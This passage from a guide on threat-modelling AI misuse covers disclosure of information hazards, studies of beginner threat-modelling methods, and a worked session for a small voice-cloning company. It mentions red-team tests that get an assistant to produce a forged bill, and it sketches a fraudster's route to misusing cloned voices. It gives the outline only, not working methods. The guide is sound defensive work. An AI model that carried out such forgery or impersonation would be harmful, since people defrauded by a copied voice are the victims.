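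Evaluators can agree in advance what will count as dangerous. This makes it harder for a team to call a result hazardous merely because it is embarrassing. SecureBio's published principles refer to a set of biological requests that models should refuse, and to consultation with people from universities, civil society and governments. SecureBio also reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use are inadequate.

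Researchers can avoid producing some dangerous information by measuring how much AI helps with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these "benign proxy tasks", such as growing low-risk bacteria. The drawback is that researchers must then infer how much AI would help with the harmful task.

After an exercise produces something sensitive, different readers need different amounts of detail. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government AI bodies, recommends openness by default but distinguishes between the public, trusted organisations and the developer. Suppose a tester gets the writing assistant to produce a false repair bill. The team could report publicly that a person of ordinary skill succeeded within an hour, and could tell a government institute what general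 kind of method worked. The developer would need the exact wording to fix the fault.

The same approach works for a dangerous set of test questions. The AAIMES Network suggests that evaluators describe how they made and checked the questions, perhaps with a few artificial examples, but keep the set private. They should also consider what an attacker could infer from what they publish. Some evaluators withhold harmless questions too, because developers could train models on them and make the test useless. A report should therefore give the reason for each omission.

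Participants in the workshop on risk modelling suggested that the structure of a risk model may often be more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. For misuse, that seems right only for the broad structure, because an attacker can use a detailed fault tree to find an alternative when a safeguard blocks the first route. The participants themselves would share detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

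### Who decides what to publish

A team that has spent months on a threat model is badly placed to judge its dangers alone. The team may want recognition for its work, or may be so familiar with the material that it no longer seems alarming. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, publishes material on AI and biology only after domain experts have reviewed it, according to its *AI-Bio Workstream*.

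*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure, because an exception for information hazards could become a cover for "selective opacity". Each restriction would be decided by a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one external specialist. A public log would record what kinds of material the committee had withheld, who had signed the decision and when they would reconsider it. The committee could refuse a restriction because the paperwork was incomplete. This puts the burden of proof on those who want secrecy, which is reasonable for most AI research but risky for a threat model about mass-casualty weapons, because a paperwork error could lead to the publication of dangerous information.

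Outside evaluators also need protection from the developers they assess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. The developer could have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators kept control of the text. SecureBio does not let developers remove unfavourable findings, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. That statement helps readers tell whether a redaction removed hazardous details or a result.

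The people who can fix a vulnerability should usually hear about it before the public does. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping a model's specific vulnerabilities private until the developer has fixed them, or for a set period such as 12 months. A deadline gives a slow developer a reason to act, but it also means that researchers may share a vulnerability before it is fixed.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. Even the announcement is an idea hazard, because rivals now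 know that there is something to find. But organisations must replace the vulnerable cryptography with newer standards, and few would hurry without being told why, although they can make the change without knowing how the attack works.

### A weakness in DNA screening

In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft and their partners found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They wrote up the work for an AI safety workshop. A US National Security Council official who read the paper there told them they probably should not distribute it, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

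The researchers kept the weakness confidential and spent ten months working with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on tests and fixes. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that they copied the practice of security researchers, who keep a newly found software flaw secret until a fix is available. They delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the improved software. Nobody made the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic. Leaving that question open was reasonable, since answering it would have meant making possible toxins.

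After the fixes, the researchers still had to decide what to publish, because the methods and the remaining failures might still help an attacker. They spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study.

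*Science* published the paper in October 2025 after the researchers arranged restricted access to the sensitive data and code. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the material in several tiers by hazard. Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The nonprofit can release material when the danger has passed, and must hand the collection to another trusted organisation if it closes. Microsoft funded an endowment to keep the scheme running.

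To Microsoft's knowledge, this was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted tiered access to manage an information hazard. The decision shows that tiered access can satisfy reviewers who would not accept a vague paper. It is not yet evidence that the committee can recognise an impostor, or that enough independent scientists will apply for access to scrutinise the work properly.

The researchers also had two advantages that many threat modellers lack. They could identify the companies that needed to act, and those companies could fix most of the problem within months. If a threat model exposes a weakness that nobody knows how to fix, there is no obvious point at which publication becomes safe. A team without specialist reviewers would do better to refer such a finding to someone who has such reviewers than to decide alone when to publish.

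## How small and non-specialist teams run an exercise

Most organisations that offer AI to the public could not pay for a laboratory trial or a panel of experts. They include start-ups that build products on another company's model, university research groups, charities that give advice through a chatbot, and open-source developers who adapt a model and publish the result. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance still gives such teams a role in managing misuse, because how they adapt a model and what safeguards they add can change the risk.

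Some trials and models take far more resources than a small team has. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and one of SaferAI's quantitative models can take up to a month of part-time work. Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both AI and the field at risk, so money alone would not solve the problem.

Small teams also have nowhere secure to keep dangerous material, and they see little of how other people use the underlying model. A start-up may be able to read its own customers' requests but not those of other companies' customers, while an open-source developer sees nothing once someone has downloaded the files. But a small team usually knows its own product well and can often change it the same week.

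### How much beginners miss

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured how well 57 master's students in computer science used STRIDE, a method Shostack had thought suitable for non-experts. In the first two years of the study, 41 students formed ten teams. After three lectures and a four-hour practical class, they had about ten days to analyse an online newspaper system using Microsoft's published lists of possible threats. Two security experts decided which of those threats applied and marked the teams' reports.

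| Threats per team | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.1 | 8 | 53 |
| Missed | 38.7 | 2 | 52 |
| Incorrect | 4.9 | 1 | 15 |

On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but teams found only 36% of the threats that applied. One team found 53 out of 55, which raises the 36% average. The median team found 15 or 16 out of about 60, roughly a quarter.

The students did not seem to realise how much they had missed, rating two of the four steps "easy" and the other two "normal". Teams that found it harder to search for threats tended to find more of them, but teams that spent longer on the task did not. Ten teams are too few to establish either pattern firmly, but beginners who find the exercise easy have some reason to doubt their results.

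In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. They spent about 74 hours per team, up from 25, and found 31% of the threats.

These figures could make beginners look worse than they are. Scandariato and colleagues counted threats without weighing their severity, so the teams may have found the most important ones. The students were also studying a system that other people had designed, whereas a small company knows its own product. But the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had no more than two hours. They also had a checklist, and no comparable list exists for everything a customer might do with a general-purpose AI product. A small team looking for misuse will therefore probably miss a good deal too.

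The exercise still improved the students' work. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first they assumed that users would log in somehow, but after using STRIDE they often considered how the system could prove its own identity to customers, for example to prevent scams.

### Choosing a method

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University compared STRIDE with two methods that focus more on the attacker. Security Cards prompt a group to discuss who could be harmed and what an attacker's motives, resources and methods might be. In Persona non Grata, the group describes an imaginary unwelcome user in detail and works out how that person would abuse the product.

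More than 250 people took part, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either a drone or an aircraft maintenance app, then learned another and applied it to the other system. The ease-of-learning ratings in the table come from *Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems* (Shevchenko, Frye and Woody, 2018).

| Method | Teams | Results | Easy to learn? |
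|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Varied greatly between teams | Medium |
| Security Cards | 23 | Found the most types of threat, with many false alarms, and varied between teams | Yes |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | Consistent, with few false alarms, but covered only some types of threat | Yes |

*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) reports that no method led teams to find most of the valid threats, and that teams using some of the methods never found certain types of threat. The low rate of discovery in Scandariato's study was therefore probably not specific to STRIDE or to that group of students.

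For misuse, Persona non Grata seems the best starting point for beginners. It starts with a person who wants something, whereas STRIDE starts with a diagram of the product and can miss a customer who harms others while the product works as intended. The team can then go through the headings of the Security Cards to look for what it has missed. The Software Engineering Institute combined all three methods in a similar way, expecting more complete and consistent results, but the evidence for the combination is thin. *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) describes a trial on one medium-sized project, whose managers had the method tailored to their interests. The trial did not support general conclusions.

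Teams using the same method often find different threats, so it also helps to have people work separately and then combine their lists. In another of the institute's studies, 108 students in teams of three or four invented unwelcome users for the same drone. They produced 323 valid threats, and the researchers developed a way to merge individual threats into new personas and check for duplicates. A four-person company can do this on a small scale by having everyone list possible attackers separately before the discussion starts.

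A team that prefers STRIDE does not need to spend long choosing between its variants. In an experiment described in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, teams that checked each connection in a diagram did slightly better than teams that checked each component, but the difference was not significant. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) warns that the amount of information on STRIDE may overwhelm newcomers and cause them to miss important points.

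### Who should be in the room

Suppose a four-person company sells a tool that reads text aloud in the customer's own voice. Customers upload a short recording, and the tool uses a larger developer's model to imitate the voice. Most customers make training videos. The company's staff are two programmers, a designer and a manager who answers customers' emails. They worry that someone could use the tool to impersonate another person and ask for money.

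Mead recommends including at least three groups in a session: people who use or buy the system, people who build it, and cybersecurity experts. The company has plenty of builders and can invite a customer and a friend who works in security. But the victims of impersonation fraud belong to none of these groups, so a team could follow Mead's advice and still include nobody who knows the victims. The person who receives the false message has probably never heard of the company, and the person whose voice the fraudster copies may not have either.

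The Security Cards help with this because one of their four subjects is human impact, which includes financial and emotional well-being and relationships (Software Engineering Institute, 2017). The institute's course also shows how to describe an ordinary user in detail, such as Thomas, a 76-year-old retired accountant who enjoys spending time with his grandchildren. The company could write a similar description of a possible victim and use it to think through how the fraud would affect that person.

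But an imaginary pensioner can only behave as the team expects pensioners to behave. The course warns that such descriptions cannot replace contact with real people, and suggests interviewing four or five carefully chosen representatives. The company invites a volunteer from a charity that helps victims of fraud. She tells the company that many victims are too ashamed to report what happened, so it should not assume it will hear about most cases.

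### A session from scope to review date

The company begins by settling the scope. Mead tells teams to agree on definitions, state what they want to protect and gather any useful documents. Microsoft adds that teams should decide what the system must never do and examine the product as it operates, since design documents may describe a simpler version. The company writes that its tool must never speak in the voice of someone who has not agreed to it. While trying the live product, the designer notices that the free trial accepts any recording and requires no payment card. The team leaves the theft of customers' recordings for another session, because that is a threat to the system.

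The team then describes the threat actors, writing down each unwelcome user's motive, goal, skills and resources. "Martin" wants money, works alone and can't program. He has a weekend, £100 and a recording of a stranger from a public video. "Carol" has a grudge against a former colleague and wants to embarrass him. Mead advises against rejecting unlikely ideas at this stage, so the team also records a suggestion that a foreign government might fake a minister's speech.

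The team then traces each pathway and drops actors who are unlikely or have no realistic way to use the tool. It drops the foreign government, which would probably have better tools of its own. It keeps Martin, because he could make a voice from the recording, produce a message asking for money, send it to the stranger's relatives and collect the payment. For each remaining case, a team using Mead's method records the actor, purpose, target, action, result, severity and type of threat. A team that prefers diagrams can draw the steps as an attack tree with the defences added. *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025) found that 38 bachelor's students with limited technical backgrounds broadly accepted such diagrams, although people can like a method without finding more threats with it.

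Writing out the action in full helps expose weak ideas. In the category with the most errors in Scandariato's study, the most common mistakes were unrealistic threats, often described too vaguely to show how the attack could work. "Criminals could use our tool for fraud" is similarly vague, so a team can't use it to choose a safeguard.

The team next reviews existing safeguards. The company's terms of service forbid impersonation, but nothing enforces the rule. Everyone had assumed that the model's developer would screen out fraud. The draft NIST guidance suggests that companies in this position start with information from the developer, so the manager asks the developer. It replies that it screens text for violent threats but cannot tell whose voice a customer uploads. Banks may stop some of the payments, but the company has no influence over that.

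Risk analysts commonly set priorities by multiplying the severity of a harm by its likelihood. Microsoft advises against this for very large systems, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends ranking risks by severity and using likelihood to choose the response, such as automatic controls for frequent problems and human review for rare ones.

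This argument about scale is much weaker for a small company. If the voice tool produces 20,000 clips a month, a one-in-a-million event will happen about once every four years. Ranking by severity alone can also lead a small team to spend the afternoon on faked speeches that start wars and leave the free trial open to Martin. Small teams already tend to prefer exotic scenarios, which are more interesting to discuss. Mead reduces this problem by removing actors without a realistic pathway before ranking the rest. The company ranks Martin first and Carol second, and finds that much the same safeguards would work against both.

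Finally, the team gives each safeguard an owner and sets a review date. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, treat following up on safeguards as part of the method. Small teams often neglect this because the people who wrote the document return to their usual work and nobody is assigned to update it. Shevchenko and colleagues advise repeating some steps when the system changes, and setting milestones because nobody gets a threat model right the first time. The company will review its document in three months, or sooner if it adds a feature, changes the underlying model or hears of an impersonation.

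It chooses four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers must read out a sentence that the site picks at random before the tool copies their voice | Stops people from using a recording found online | First programmer | Colleagues try to use one another's old recordings |
| The free trial offers only ready-made voices | Removes the easiest anonymous route | Designer | Someone opens a new trial account |
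| The company can trace a clip to the account that made it | Lets the company close the account and help investigators | Second programmer | The programmer traces a test clip |
| Anyone can report a copied voice on a public page | Gives victims who are not customers a way to complain | Manager | The charity volunteer tries the page |

The team considered blocking every script that asks for money, but this would also have blocked charities' appeals. The chosen safeguards take each honest customer about a minute. Martin may just switch to another voice tool, in which case the safeguards will prevent less fraud than the company hopes. They are still worth having because they barely inconvenience customers and he may not find a tool that is as easy to use. After hearing from the volunteer, the company also agrees not to treat a lack of complaints as proof that the safeguards work.

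### What a small team can reuse

A small team can usually start from published material. It can use Zhang's six attributes as a reminder to state an actor's time and money, and the headings of the Security Cards as a prompt to consider motives and victims. Developers' reports of real misuse, such as Anthropic's account of the dating fraud, show what people have already tried. The draft NIST guidance says that its practices may vary with a developer's size and resources, so a small team can adopt the parts it can manage.

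Lists of known threats can help beginners a great deal if they are easy to use. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that compares a diagram of an AI system with published catalogues and suggests threats. Four experts had identified 44 threats to a healthcare platform. Seven people with no cybersecurity knowledge then analysed the same platform with the tool, and four of them, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, found all the relevant threats.

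These people did far better than most of the student teams, who also had lists but had to search through them. However, the comparison favours the tool, because its 96 threats included all those the experts had found, so a person who accepted every suggestion would have missed none of these. Von der Assen and colleagues say that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but do not report how many irrelevant ones users kept. The catalogues cover attacks on AI systems, so a similar tool for misuse would need a different list.

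Teams should be more careful about reusing tools that produce numbers. In a second test, a legal advice company considered using AI to draft letters. It estimated that it might lose customers because of a data leak between zero and five times in ten years, losing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. Multiplying the midpoints gives 2.5 × 300,000, or 750,000 francs. The tool's middle estimate was 1,822,151 francs, more than twice as much, and the paper does not explain the difference. A small team can catch such discrepancies by doing a rough calculation by hand before trusting the software.

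### When to stop and refer the matter

A team without specialists should stop when the next question is how someone could carry out a biological or chemical attack or a serious cyberattack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may lack the expertise to assess such risks, that the relevant information may be closely guarded, and that imitating an attacker realistically may be dangerous or unethical. An untrained team is therefore unlikely to reach a reliable answer and might produce dangerous information while trying. Asking its own product for harmful instructions as a test has the same drawbacks, and the provider may reasonably mistake the team for a real attacker.

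The right recipient depends on what the team has found:

| Concern | Where to take it |
|---|---|
| The product might help with a biological, chemical or serious cyber harm | The model's developer, or a government AI institute |
| The underlying model has a fault that could lead to misuse | The model's developer |
| Someone appears to be committing a crime with the product | The police, and the model's developer if its model is involved |
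| A research group's own biological work could be misused | The group's institution |

For the last case, Hattab's assessment is meant for individual researchers and groups as well as institutions. The first message in any referral can be short. It can name the product, describe the general kind of harm and say why the team is worried. The recipient can then arrange a secure way to send anything sensitive.

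A team can still make decisions after it stops the analysis. Suppose a charity offers farmers a chatbot and wonders whether it might reveal how to make a poison. The charity can limit the chatbot to questions about crops, keep the developer's safeguards switched on and delay any feature that worries it, without learning anything about poisons. Open-source developers cannot recall a released model, so they have a stronger reason to ask for advice before release.

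A large developer may not reply to a four-person company, and a government institute may take months. While it waits, the team can follow Microsoft's advice to rethink any feature that it cannot defend without unacceptable harm, since the lack of a reply is a poor reason to launch it.

### AI assistants as session helpers

*AI-Assisted Threat Modeling*, guidance from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, tells teams not to have AI write their threat models. It argues that much of the value comes from thinking through the system together, and that an AI assistant does not know the team's circumstances. It recommends using AI to review a finished draft, argue about possible attacks or explain unfamiliar terms. Teams can also ask the AI whether a product change affects the threat model, which could help keep the document up to date.

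The argument about circumstances has weakened because AI agents can now read all of a small company's code and documents. The argument about thinking together is stronger, since it would hold even if the assistant wrote a better document than the team. The voice company learned about its open trial because people who could close it were looking at the product. Equinor offers no measurements to support either argument.

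Studies suggest that AI can produce believable threats. In *Auspex* (2025), eight experts reviewed threat models that an AI assistant had produced for particular systems. They agreed that the threats were clear and mostly agreed that they were realistic. But people who judge the threats on a list may not notice what is missing from it, and missed threats were the students' main problem. Experts can also recognise a bad suggestion more easily than beginners. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a plan for an experiment, points out that earlier studies of threat analysis had not investigated how to help people judge whether a threat is real.

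A small team will probably get the most from an AI assistant by finishing its own list of threats first and then asking the assistant what is missing. The voice company's assistant might suggest a fraudster who imitates a manager to deceive an employee, which nobody on the team had considered. The team should test each suggestion the way it tested its own ideas, by writing out how the attack would work in this product. Asking the same model five times does not provide five independent opinions, for the same reason that SaferAI's simulated experts were not independent.

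Equinor also advises giving the assistant plenty of context, including records of who has access to what and how the team runs its system. That should improve the answers, but the same documents would help an intruder, and the guidance does not discuss confidentiality. The legal advice company faced a similar problem with its clients' letters. The controls it chose included removing personal details before the text reached the AI model and having a person check the output.

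The voice company can likewise replace customers' names, leave out passwords and unfixed weaknesses, and check how long the assistant's provider keeps conversations. It could also use software that runs on its own computers. Von der Assen's tool, for example, keeps diagrams in the user's browser and sends data elsewhere only to calculate losses. Even with these precautions, it would not be sensible to give an assistant the details of a biological, chemical or serious cyber threat, which the team should already have stopped working on.
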